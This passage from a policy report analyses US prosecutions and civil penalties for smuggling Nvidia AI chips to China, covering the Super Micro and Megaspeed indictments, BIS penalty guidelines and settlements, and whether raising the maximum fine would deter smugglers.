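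On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, and allegations about Megaspeed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors say Shao used his own companies to pay for and place orders so that nobody would see who the real buyers were. Those buyers were Megaspeed and Chinese customers, one of them a conglomerate linked to China's military. One of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

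The new indictment relies heavily on messages, which Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes in detail. Super Micro stopped selling to Megaspeed for compliance reasons around late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to use the Japanese front company instead, and wrote that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July, after Nvidia had also cut off Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly texted Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

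If the messages are genuine, they are strong evidence that Liaw was evading his own company's controls. But that is not itself an export crime, because a sale to a Singapore company could have been legal at the time. Prosecutors still have to prove that Liaw knew the shipments were illegal, and Sun's testimony may matter more for that than the messages do.

Liaw denies the charges and is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware reported that the judge first set the trial for 2 November 2026. Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it was delayed to March 2027 after the defence disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. EconoTimes reports that Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027.

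Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that the defendants broke its policies and that it is cooperating. In August the company announced that an inquiry led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Gerut (2026) in Fortune. That finding covered only current managers, and Liaw had already left the board. BIS investigators opened the case before the FBI took it up, according to Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026), which summarised a CBS News report.

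### When the defendant is abroad

Shao is a fugitive, and American officials believe he is in China. Chang lives in Taiwan and is also at large. A federal court cannot begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan. Unless the two men travel to a country that will hand them over, they may not be tried for years.

An indictment still has some use because it makes international travel and banking riskier for the defendants and warns other companies not to deal with them. People who do business in the United States are also easier to catch. Yuan lives in Canada, but he ran an American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, and agents arrested him in Virginia.

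Foreign prosecutors can sometimes bring cases that American prosecutors cannot. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, another Blackwell chip, entered China. Such cases depend on a foreign government being willing to use its own police time. Authorities in mainland China, where most of the final buyers are, have no reason to help because receiving restricted chips is legal there.

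### The main cases

The table gives prosecutors' allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty or received a sentence.

| Case | Value and chips | Method | Main charges | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang, California | Tens of millions of dollars; AI chips | Shipments through Malaysia | Violating ECRA | Arrested August 2025 |
| Hsu and Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million, including attempts; H100s and H200s | False shipping papers | Smuggling and unlawful export | Pleaded guilty October 2025; sentencing scheduled for 18 February 2026 |
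| Gong and Yuan, Texas | Part of the same investigation; Nvidia GPUs | False labels and buyers (Gong); coaching inspectors (Yuan) | Conspiracy to smuggle (Gong); conspiracy to violate ECRA (Yuan) | Pleaded not guilty; trial delayed June 2026 |
| Ho, Li, Raymond and a fourth man, Florida | $3.89 million in payments; 400 A100s sent, 50 H200s and ten supercomputers attempted | Sham property company; route through Malaysia and Thailand | Conspiracy, smuggling, money laundering | Arrested November 2025 |
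| Liaw, Chang, Sun and Shao, New York | $2.5 billion of servers, $510 million traced to China; H100s, H200s and B200s | Front companies and dummy servers | Conspiracies to violate ECRA, smuggle and defraud | Sun pleaded guilty October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao at large |
| Unnamed Chinese national, California | AI chips | Unlawful export to China | Conspiracy | Sentenced 12 June 2026 to a year and a day |
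| Lui, California | More than $300 million; servers with GPUs | False papers; route through Malaysia and Singapore | Conspiracy to violate ECRA, and two other counts | Arrested 1 October 2026 |

The last case is against Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. Dennis reports that Lui's company is called Earthmade Computer and that prosecutors traced $176 million in wire payments. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes a route through Malaysia and Singapore.

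### Sentences compared with the maximum

When the Justice Department announced the Texas case, the law firm Arnold & Porter warned companies of "significant prison exposure" in *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The one chip-smuggling sentence in the table was modest. A federal court in California sentenced the defendant to a year and a day, about 5% of ECRA's 20-year maximum, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). The extra day helps the defendant because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year.

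Some other export cases have ended in much longer sentences. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer, received 63 months, or 26% of 20 years, over a scheme to send chips with military uses to China. A Texas judge gave the same sentence to a man who conspired to export guns to Iraq, according to the department's *Sugar Land man sentenced for role in conspiracy involving smuggling firearms*. Both men went to trial and lost, and the jury also convicted Shih of mail fraud and other crimes, so neither case compares closely with that of a chip smuggler who pleads guilty.

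Federal sentencing guidelines help explain why the sentences match. Judges start from the guidelines, which they must consider but need not follow. For a first offender who evaded national security controls, the guidelines have long recommended 63 to 78 months, with reductions for pleading guilty or cooperating. Unlike the guidelines for fraud, they do not automatically recommend more prison time for more valuable goods. A smuggler who moves $300 million worth of servers could therefore start from the same range as one who moves $3 million, though a judge can take the difference into account.

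Besides prison, Hsu, a naturalised citizen, could lose his citizenship and be deported, according to a warning in his plea agreement reported by CyberScoop. For someone with a business and a family in Texas, that may be a greater threat than another year in prison.

Judges have kept these sentences well below the criminal maximum, so the sentences are not evidence that the maximum is too low. Peters had asked for a higher limit only on civil penalties.

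### What the run of cases can show

Dennis counted eleven people charged between November 2025 and October 2026, in four cases involving roughly $974 million. That total includes the $510 million that prosecutors traced in the Super Micro case; using the $2.5 billion figure instead would raise it to nearly $3 billion. The Financial Times found that Chinese distributors sold about $974 million worth in just three months of 2025.

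Seven of the eleven faced charges before Peters testified, four in Florida and three in Texas. Since then prosecutors have charged at least Liaw, Chang, Sun, Lui and Shao. Adding Kelly, Zheng and English would make eight, but over more than nine months rather than about three. So prosecutors did not charge people faster after the hearing, at least in the main cases. But they pursued much bigger shipments, worth about $810 million on the cautious figure, up from about $164 million. They also moved from charging small resellers to charging a co-founder of one of the largest server makers.

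Most of the newer cases concern conduct from earlier years. Prosecutors date the start of the Super Micro scheme to October 2023, more than two years before the first charges. Because of this delay, an increase in indictments during 2026 is almost no evidence of how many chips smugglers moved that year. It could reflect a surge of smuggling in 2024 and 2025, better investigation in those years, or both.

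A rise in criminal cases does not on its own show that smuggling has increased. Suppose there were 100 smuggling schemes in one year and prosecutors charged 5% of them, bringing five cases. If they brought ten cases the next year, there might have been 200 schemes with 5% charged, 100 with 10% charged, or 50 with 20% charged.

The defendants are not a representative sample of smugglers. Most lived, worked or had a company in the United States, and several left written evidence. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that the Texas scheme was surprising because it ran directly through the United States, "where law enforcement is much more active", and asked how many more like it there were. A network that buys through Singapore, pays through Hong Kong and leaves no incriminating texts is much less likely to appear in the table.

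Prices in China would be a useful check on whether prosecutions have made smuggling riskier. If so, sellers should now be charging more than the 50% markup of 2025, though rising demand for chips could also raise the markup.

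## Working out a civil penalty

BIS can fine a company for an illegal export without proving that anyone meant to break the law. It only has to show that the violation probably happened, a much lower standard than prosecutors face.

Many cases end in a settlement. BIS typically sends the company a proposed charging letter with the dates and values of the violations and a calculated fine. The company then has 30 days to respond, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. If the company fights the charges, BIS can add violations and ask for more than it would accept in a settlement.

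### From violations to a base amount

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) contains the guidelines that officials use to calculate a settlement. Officials first count the violations. An exporter who misclassifies a server may commit three violations by shipping it without the required licence and making two false statements on the export declaration. In a settlement, however, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation for each transaction. The count matters most for cheap goods, because the statutory maximum for each violation is at least about $374,000, whatever the goods cost.

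Officials then value each transaction, normally from the invoice or customs declaration. A server's value can change along its route. At the prices the Financial Times reported in 2025, a server with eight B200s cost about $326,000 in the United States and up to $489,000 in China. The maximum fine would be about $652,000 for an American seller and $978,000 for a reseller who sold it in China. For leased equipment, BIS generally uses the value of the lease. A company that illegally leased out $10 million worth of servers for $2 million would face a maximum fine of $4 million.

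The director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement next decides whether the case is particularly serious ("egregious"). The director looks mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much the export could harm national security or foreign policy. BIS can impose a fine without proving intent, but intent can make the fine much larger. The potential harm would weigh heavily in a case of smuggling Blackwell chips to China, because BIS refuses licences for those exports by default.

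Finally, officials ask whether the company reported the violation itself. The answers determine the limit on the base amount:

| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the violation | Up to half the transaction value | Up to half the statutory maximum |
| Company did not disclose it | Up to the full transaction value | Up to the statutory maximum |

BIS adopted this version in September 2024. Until then, the base amount in a non-egregious case could not exceed $125,000 if the company had disclosed the violation, or $250,000 if it had not. For a disclosed $100 million shipment, the change raised the limit from $125,000 to $50 million. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) covers BIS's rule changes up to June 2026 and lists no further revision of the table.

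BIS can then reduce the base amount if the company cooperated exceptionally well, corrected the problem quickly or would probably have received a licence had it applied. It can increase the amount if managers hid the violation or ignored warnings. The company's size, past record and the quality of its compliance programme can raise or lower the penalty. BIS used to offer set discounts, such as up to 25% for a first offence, but dropped them in 2024 because companies misunderstood which reductions they were entitled to.

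The words "up to" give officials a lot of discretion. Two officials could both follow the guidelines and propose fines that differ by millions of dollars, and the only firm limit is the statutory maximum.

### A $10 million shipment and a $50,000 part

The fixed amount in the statutory maximum was exactly $374,474 at the time of the February hearing, so twice the transaction value is the higher limit only for goods worth more than $187,237. Suppose one company exports $10 million worth of servers and another exports a $50,000 part, and each commits a single violation:

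| | $10 million of servers | $50,000 part |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory maximum | $20 million | $374,474 |
| Base amount, not egregious, disclosed | Up to $5 million | Up to $25,000 |
| Base amount, not egregious, not disclosed | Up to $10 million | Up to $50,000 |
| Base amount, egregious, disclosed | Up to $10 million | Up to $187,237 |
| Base amount, egregious, not disclosed | Up to $20 million | Up to $374,474 |

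Disclosure halves the limit in every case. This could save the server company $10 million in an egregious case, but it could save the other company only $25,000 in an ordinary one, which may be less than its lawyers charge to prepare the disclosure. For a significant violation, BIS recommends that the company review five years of exports and normally allows 180 days to submit the full account. Minor violations need only a short report, and BIS generally closes those cases within 60 days with no action or a warning letter.

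Relative to value, the maximum penalty is much higher for low-value shipments. The company with the $50,000 part could pay about 7.5 times the part's value, while the server company could pay only twice its shipment's value. A smuggler who split the $10 million order into 200 shipments of $50,000 to attract less attention would raise the total maximum from $20 million to about $75 million.

Whether disclosure saves a company money depends on how likely it is to get caught otherwise. If the $10 million case is not egregious and BIS charges the full base amount, the fine is $5 million with disclosure and $10 million if the company stays silent and BIS finds out. A company that considers only the fine does better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery is above 50%.

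In 2024, BIS tried to change this calculation by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. If BIS raised the fine to the $20 million maximum for that reason, disclosure would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was above 25%. Disclosure can also help a company avoid prosecution, as it did for Bosch in June 2026. A professional smuggler has little use for the discount, because claiming it means confessing to a crime.

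### How real settlements compare

BIS's settlements mostly fit the guidelines, though the published amounts don't always reveal how officials reached them.

| Company | Export | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chip-making equipment to China | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch | Sensors and software to Huawei | $72.4 million | $36 million | 0.5 |
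| Cadence | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 2.1 |
| Exyte | Goods transferred within China | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |
| Coastal PVA Technology | Brushes for making chips, to China | $400,088 | $1.7 million, suspended | 4.2 |
| Luminultra | Testing equipment to Iran | $33,661 | $685,051 | 20 |
| Haas Automation | Machine parts to Russia and China | $29,254 | $1.5 million | 51 |

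Applied Materials made 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer on the Entity List, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The company sent ion implanters, machines used in making chips, to South Korea for assembly and then on to China. BIS put their value at about $126 million and fined the company twice that. Only the bottom right-hand cell of the guidelines table allows a base amount that high, so BIS probably judged the case egregious and gave no credit for disclosure. BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, often much less, according to an article on Mondaq.

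The violations began with a legal mistake. Miller & Chevalier explain that Applied Materials' compliance staff used a test from import law to decide that assembly in South Korea had turned the machines into Korean products. But the company had moved the assembly there to avoid losing business after the US restricted its customer, which probably made the mistake look less innocent.

Bosch's compliance staff also misread a rule, but Bosch reported itself. The figures in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) match the guidelines' limit for a disclosed case that is not egregious, which is half the transaction value. On the same terms, Applied Materials would have faced a base amount of no more than $63 million. The clearest sign that officials work from the table is a smaller case in the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report, in which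 Andritz paid exactly half the $3,154,794.36 value of the machine parts it reexported to Russia.

Cadence's penalty was almost $5 million more than twice the value of the goods, probably because some of its 61 violations involved cheap items, and the maximum penalty for each of those was the fixed amount instead of twice the item's value. BIS had strong grounds for a severe penalty. It said Cadence had reason to know that its customer was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, and that exports to a linked organisation continued after Cadence's lawyers had spotted the warning signs.

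Cadence also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. BIS suspended half of its civil penalty until the company paid the criminal penalty. Miller & Chevalier put the combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million. The guidelines allow BIS to reduce a fine when the company is already paying a substantial criminal penalty.

BIS held Exyte, a German engineering company, responsible for "causing" 13 violations in which independent distributors transferred goods to SMIC, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). The penalty was slightly more than half of the roughly $2.8 million value reported in Crowell & Moring's *Export Control Compliance*, even though Exyte had disclosed the violations and cooperated. BIS may have started from the limit for an ordinary disclosed case and added a little, or treated the case as egregious and then given a discount. The case is a warning for server makers, which also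 often sell through distributors.

The smallest exports led to the largest fines in proportion to their value. Luminultra paid about 91% of the maximum for two violations, one of which involved false statements on an export filing. Haas paid 51 times the value of its parts, but this was less than a tenth of its maximum, which was nearly $16 million because it had 42 violations.

### No fine yet for smuggling AI chips

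Like the three penalties Peters cited in February, those BIS has announced since do not appear to have been for smuggling AI chips. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, found in May 2026 that almost all of the year's penalties over chip exports to China involved goods sent to SMIC. Those goods help China make its own chips, which matters for national security.

Officials' accounts show the same division. *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler's (2026) written testimony to the House in July, listed three landmark civil settlements, with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch. Its only example involving advanced chips was the criminal case against the three people connected with Super Micro. In November, a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. It also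 reported a rise in monetary penalties, but only for export cases as a whole.

There are some good reasons for this. BIS may wait for a criminal case to finish before it settles the civil one, and a front company with an empty bank account can't pay a large fine. But civil penalties would be particularly useful against an established seller that missed obvious warning signs, because BIS would not have to prove wilfulness. For the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors traced to China in the Super Micro case, the maximum civil penalty would be just over $1 billion for any company BIS held liable for all of the shipments.

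The closest thing to a civil case over AI chips involves TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC made a chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, that matched one inside the Ascend 910B AI processor from Huawei, which was on the Entity List. In April 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC could pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation, according to Claims Journal (2025). TSMC replied that it obeys the law and has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, Verdict reported.

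The size of the possible fine is a weaker guide to how many chips Huawei obtained than Tom's Hardware suggested. If BIS charged the maximum, a $1 billion fine would imply $500 million worth of chips. If it charged the full value in an ordinary undisclosed case, the chips would be worth $1 billion, and if TSMC received the discount for disclosure, they could be worth $2 billion. TSMC would still be liable if Sophgo deceived it, but BIS would find it harder to call the case egregious unless TSMC had ignored signs of where the chips were going.

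More than a year later, no resolution of the case had been made public. Huizenga was still waiting for a penalty in February 2026, and Kessler's list of landmark settlements in July did not include one for this case. Elizabeth Warren still cited the 2025 report of a possible fine in a letter that month, which the Senate Banking Committee published. Her office's announcement, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), quoted her warning that companies like Huawei could "once again divert millions of advanced AI chips to China."

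### Why officials give different yearly totals

Kessler told the House that total penalties "imposed by BIS" rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Peters had earlier told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that export enforcement brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties in fiscal year 2025. Both 2025 figures agree with the annual report, but they cover different months and different kinds of payment.

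| Millions of dollars | Calendar 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | 10 | 108 | 108 |
| Criminal fines | included below | 84 | included below |
| All criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | 6 | 171 | 216 |
| Total | 16 | 279 | 324 |

Peters's $192 million is the $108 million in civil penalties plus the $84 million in criminal fines. Adding forfeitures and restitution, which Peters listed separately, gives about $279 million. Kessler's $324 million includes all of these types of payment but covers calendar 2025 instead of fiscal 2025, so it leaves out October to December 2024 and includes October to December 2025.

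Kessler's description is misleading in one respect, because two thirds of the $324 million came from criminal cases, in which BIS agents investigate but courts impose the penalties. The civil penalties that BIS imposed itself rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025. Without the $95 million from Cadence, the 2025 civil total would be about $13 million.

Comparing 2025 with 2024 also makes the increase look larger than a longer comparison would. The Commerce and Justice Departments' joint statement on Megaspeed described an "eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration", but the figure matches BIS's comparison of 2025 with 2024 alone. In 2023, also under Biden, BIS fined Seagate $300 million, nearly three times the civil total for 2025, for sending $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei.

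Civil penalties have nevertheless continued to rise. Kessler said in July that BIS had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025, which would be at least $216 million. The four 2026 settlements in the table above total about $292 million, so if anything he understated the increase. Applied Materials alone accounts for 87% of that sum. BIS has become willing to impose very large fines, but one or two cases account for most of each year's total, so the totals are a poor measure of how many companies BIS punishes.

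Most companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) catches do not pay a fine. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 53 administrative cases, some of which involved only export restrictions, and issued 455 warning letters. Warning letters are appropriate for clerical errors. The $324 million headline alone could easily lead readers to overestimate the chance of a fine.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observes in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that penalties are rising while government-led training and outreach have slowed, leaving companies to rely more on their own compliance programmes. Applied Materials and Bosch both misapplied complicated rules, and training might have prevented some of those exports for much less than it cost to investigate them. Larger fines give companies good reason to hire better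 lawyers, but they don't help small exporters that have never heard of the rules.

### Suspended fines and lost export rights

BIS can suspend part or all of a fine while the company shows it can follow the rules. Coastal PVA Technology, a California manufacturer, sold brushes worth $400,088 to two Chinese companies on the Entity List without the required licences. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports that BIS suspended the company's $1.7 million penalty. The guidelines allow this when, for example, a company has a limited ability to pay. BIS can demand the money if the company breaks the agreement, but if the company complies, the government may collect nothing, even when the announced penalty is large.

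BIS can also issue a denial order, which takes away some or all of a company's right to export. Applied Materials received a three-year denial order, suspended as long as it obeys the settlement and completes two internal audits. If it breaks the agreement, BIS can activate the order and revoke its licences. For a company so dependent on exports, that would be "effectively the death penalty", according to lawyers writing on LexBlog. BIS might hesitate to do this to a company whose success is part of America's technological lead, but no chief executive would want to take that risk.

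Exyte faced a smaller version of the same threat. Its order required it to pay within 75 days to keep its export licences and privileges, according to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*. Other settlements include no fine. In fiscal 2025, BIS charged one exporter with 94 violations involving false values and poor record-keeping, then settled the case with a training requirement and a suspended three-year denial order.

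BIS can act against suspected smuggling networks before it finishes a penalty case. In February 2025 it issued a 180-day temporary denial order against a group accused of sending American goods to Russia through other countries with false shipping papers. The alleged method closely resembles those in many of the AI chip cases. A similar order could stop honest suppliers from selling more servers to a suspected front company during the investigation. It would work best against a business with a warehouse, contracts and a name that customers recognise, since a smuggler with only a rented office can register another company.

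## Whether a higher maximum would deter smugglers

A bill to raise the maximum civil penalty was already before Congress when Peters asked for an increase in February. Keith Self, the Texas Republican who questioned him about fines, had announced the ECRA Penalty Increase Act in November 2025. The bill would raise the fixed limit from $300,000 to $1.2 million per violation and the limit based on the transaction's value from twice that value to four times, according to Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025).

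When Peters told Self that fines could start at "four times the value of the unlawful transaction", he was endorsing the figure in Self's bill. IANS also quoted him as saying "dramatically higher". In his written testimony, he named no figure and said only that the administration would work with the committee on "the right level".

### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version with the same figures. In June, Self also proposed the increase as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House could vote only on amendments that its Rules Committee had approved, and it is unconfirmed whether Self's was among them or whether the December text of the defence bill includes the increase. In September,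 CSIS described legislation to raise fines as still pending. As of 8 December, the maximum had not changed.

Even if the increase passes, it will take years to show up in fines. The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* covers only violations committed on or after the day it becomes law, so the old maximum would still apply to the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. BIS also settles cases slowly. Coastal PVA Technology, the California company that sold brushes for making chips, committed its last violation in May 2024, and BIS announced the settlement almost two years later, according to KPMG.

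The increase would also leave many fines unchanged. The penalty limits for non-egregious cases don't depend on the statutory maximum, so they would stay the same unless BIS rewrote its guidelines. Bosch's penalty fits those limits. Applied Materials, by contrast, paid twice the value of its goods and could have faced a penalty of about $505 million under the higher maximum.

The senators mainly argue that penalties have not kept pace with the commercial value of American technology, according to *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports*, from the Office of Senator John Kennedy. This argument is weak for chips because a maximum of twice the value rises automatically when servers become more expensive, and BIS adjusts the fixed part for inflation every year. The better argument is that twice the value was never enough to deter smugglers. Whether that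 is true depends on how much smugglers earn and how often the government catches them.

### The comparison with arms exports

Peters compared ECRA's fixed maximum penalty of about $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million the government can fine for each illegal arms export. He mentioned that ECRA also allows a penalty of twice the transaction's value, but he gave no equivalent for arms exports.

A version of the U.S. State Department's *Civil penalty* rule allowed a fine of up to $1.2 million or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. By 2025, the fixed amount had apparently risen to $1,271,078. If the rule still allows a fine of twice the transaction's value, the two laws set the same maximum for any large shipment.

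The table compares them, using the 2025 arms figure and assuming a single violation in every row except the last.

| Value of goods | Maximum now | Maximum for arms exports | Maximum under Self's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 part | $374,474 | $1.27 million | $1.2 million |
| $268,000, the average shipment C4ADS found | $536,000 | $1.27 million | $1.2 million |
| $326,000, one server with eight B200s | $652,000 | $1.27 million | $1.3 million |
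| $10 million of servers | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| $510 million of servers, over many shipments | $1.02 billion | $1.02 billion | $2.04 billion |

The gap Peters described disappears once a shipment is worth more than about $640,000, or roughly two servers. It still matters for smugglers who send one server at a time, as the C4ADS study suggests some do. But his comparison supports only raising the fixed amount, not doubling the multiple, which is the part of the bill that would affect the big chip cases. In those cases, the maximum fine for an illegal chip export could be twice that for an illegal arms export of the same value.

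Arms exporters also usually pay far less than the maximum. One company agreed to pay $200 million for 750 violations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$200 Million Penalty for Hundreds of Export Violations*. Another agreed to pay $36 million for 116 violations, including sending technical data to China, according to the same law firm's *$36 Million Penalty, Compliance Measures Imposed for Export Violations*. These penalties average about $267,000 and $310,000 per violation, amounts BIS could already charge under its own lower maximum.

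### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler gains a share *m* of a shipment's value, and has to pay a fine of *k* times that value if BIS catches the scheme. If the chance of a fine is *p*, the average cost of fines is *p* × *k*. Smuggling stops paying when that cost exceeds the gain, which happens when

*p* > *m* ÷ *k*.

If the smuggler keeps all of the 50% markup reported in 2025, *m* is 50%. For a fine of twice the value, smuggling stops being profitable when the chance of being fined exceeds 25%. For a fine of four times the value, the threshold is 12.5%. The gain on one $326,000 server is $163,000. A 25% chance of a $652,000 fine costs $163,000 on average, so the smuggler breaks even.

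These numbers are only illustrative. Several middlemen usually share the markup, which also has to cover freight and false paperwork, so each of them gains less than 50%. At a gain of 20%, the break-even chances would be 10% and 5%. But BIS often charges much less than the maximum. If a smuggler who stands to gain 50% expects a fine equal to the value of the goods, the chance of being fined has to exceed 50% to deter them. Raising the maximum would not change that unless BIS also imposed larger fines.

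BIS does not appear to have imposed a civil fine for smuggling AI chips, so the chance of receiving one has so far been close to zero. Doubling the maximum fine would therefore add almost nothing to the expected penalty. That calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which is probably the greater deterrent for individuals living in the United States.

Seizing the chips would change the result nearly as much as doubling the fine. A smuggler who loses the shipment before delivery loses both the purchase price and the expected profit. With a 50% markup and a fine of twice the value, seizure lowers the break-even chance from 25% to about 14%, close to the 12.5% from doubling the fine without seizure. Seizure also works against a smuggler who has no other assets, though agents have to find the chips before they reach China.

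The formula assumes that the government can collect the fine. A front company might ship $10 million worth of servers, earn $5 million and keep only $1 million where American authorities can reach it. BIS could fine it $20 million under the present law or $40 million under Self's bill, but would collect $1 million in both cases. The owners would keep the other $4 million even if they were certain to be caught. A higher multiple increases what a company stands to lose only if its reachable assets are worth more than twice the shipment.

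### Who would feel a higher fine

Large American companies have the assets to pay a fine, and they usually gain less from each illegal sale than a smuggler does because they sell at normal prices. If a server maker earns a 10% profit on a sale, a fine of twice the sale's value makes such sales unprofitable on average once the chance of a fine exceeds 5%. Self's bill would lower that threshold to 2.5%. A company that calculates this way already has good reason to obey the law, and it also risks losing its right to export, which could cost far more than a fine.

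But companies don't always calculate this way. A sales manager may earn a bonus this year for a deal that leads to a fine after the manager has left. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that Liaw worked around his own company's compliance staff. Higher fines can still help by persuading directors to give compliance staff more money and the power to stop a sale. Peters testified that one aim of the increase was investment in compliance. One lawyer told Kharon that big companies "are not going to pay much attention to small penalties". That is probably true, but some penalties are already large, such as the $252 million one against Applied Materials.

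The increase would probably affect established resellers most. They have warehouses, bank accounts and supplier relationships to lose, but they may not have a compliance department that can turn down a profitable order. The maximum fine for a reseller that ships one or two servers at a time could roughly double, from an amount the reseller might survive to one that could bankrupt it. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries should also make resellers easier to fine.

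Foreign front companies would mostly ignore a higher maximum fine, because BIS would struggle to collect it. The higher fine would mainly deter the people who sell to those companies. That could still reduce smuggling, since front companies need someone to sell them servers.

### Severity and likelihood

In the simple formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of a fine. The economist Gary Becker made this kind of reasoning famous in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). By this reasoning, raising the fine is an attractive shortcut for governments, because amending a law costs much less than hiring investigators.

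Research on ordinary crime mostly gives reason to doubt that a higher maximum would deter smugglers. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One plausible reason is that offenders give little weight to a penalty that seems remote, however large it is.

Studies of companies are more relevant here and offer somewhat more support for fines. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine for water pollution at an American pulp or paper mill reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, almost entirely because other mills saw that the regulator was willing to impose fines. A review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, *What Works?* (2016),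 found the clearest evidence of deterrence where regulators combined several kinds of intervention.

Chip smugglers would probably respond less than paper mills, because a mill can't move to another country under a new name. The mills are a better comparison for Dell or Super Micro, but the study measured the effect of imposing fines, not of raising the legal limit on them. For chips, the closest equivalent would be for BIS to fine one established seller that ignored clear signs of diversion, which it can do under existing law.

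The history of export penalties also gives reason to doubt that a higher maximum would be enough. In 2007 Congress raised the maximum from $50,000 per violation to $250,000 or twice the amount involved, according to Foley & Lardner's *Coping with the New Export Control Paradigm* (2009). Yet in 2026 Kessler complained that too many businesses had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business". He said this had "changed dramatically" under the Trump administration, Torres Trade Law reported. If he is right, the change came from using the existing maximum more aggressively. He had an interest in saying so, and higher penalty totals don't show that companies behave differently. Still, his account is hard to reconcile with Peters's statement that the present penalties are too low to deter.

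Congress can both raise fines and add inspectors. On the day it approved Self's bill, the Foreign Affairs Committee also voted 41 to 3 to approve Kamlager-Dove's bill to station more export control officers abroad. The research suggests that her bill would do more against smugglers, although, unlike Self's, it has to compete for funding.

### Self-disclosure

Peters himself warned that higher fines could discourage companies from reporting their own violations. In an egregious case involving $10 million worth of servers, the highest starting point for the fine is now $10 million if the company reports the violation and $20 million if it doesn't. Self's bill would double both figures.

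| Chance of discovery | Cheaper choice | Average saving now | Average saving under Self's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Stay silent | $6 million | $12 million |
| 50% | Neither | none | none |
| 80% | Disclose | $6 million | $12 million |

A higher maximum would therefore strengthen whatever incentive the company already has. That is a problem for enforcement against chip smuggling, where the chance of discovery is probably well below 50% in most cases, so Peters was right to worry.

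BIS could fix much of the problem without Congress. If it kept the limit for disclosed cases at $10 million and let the limit for concealed ones rise to $40 million, disclosure would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery exceeded 25%. Congress could also write a larger discount into the bill, which would reassure companies that later officials could not withdraw it.

Fear of prosecution may matter more than either figure. Under an earlier BIS policy described by JD Supra, an agent and a government lawyer reviewed any disclosure of a potentially serious violation, and the Justice Department assigned its own lawyer in the most serious cases. A larger discount would therefore appeal mainly to companies that had broken the rules by mistake.

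### Small exporters

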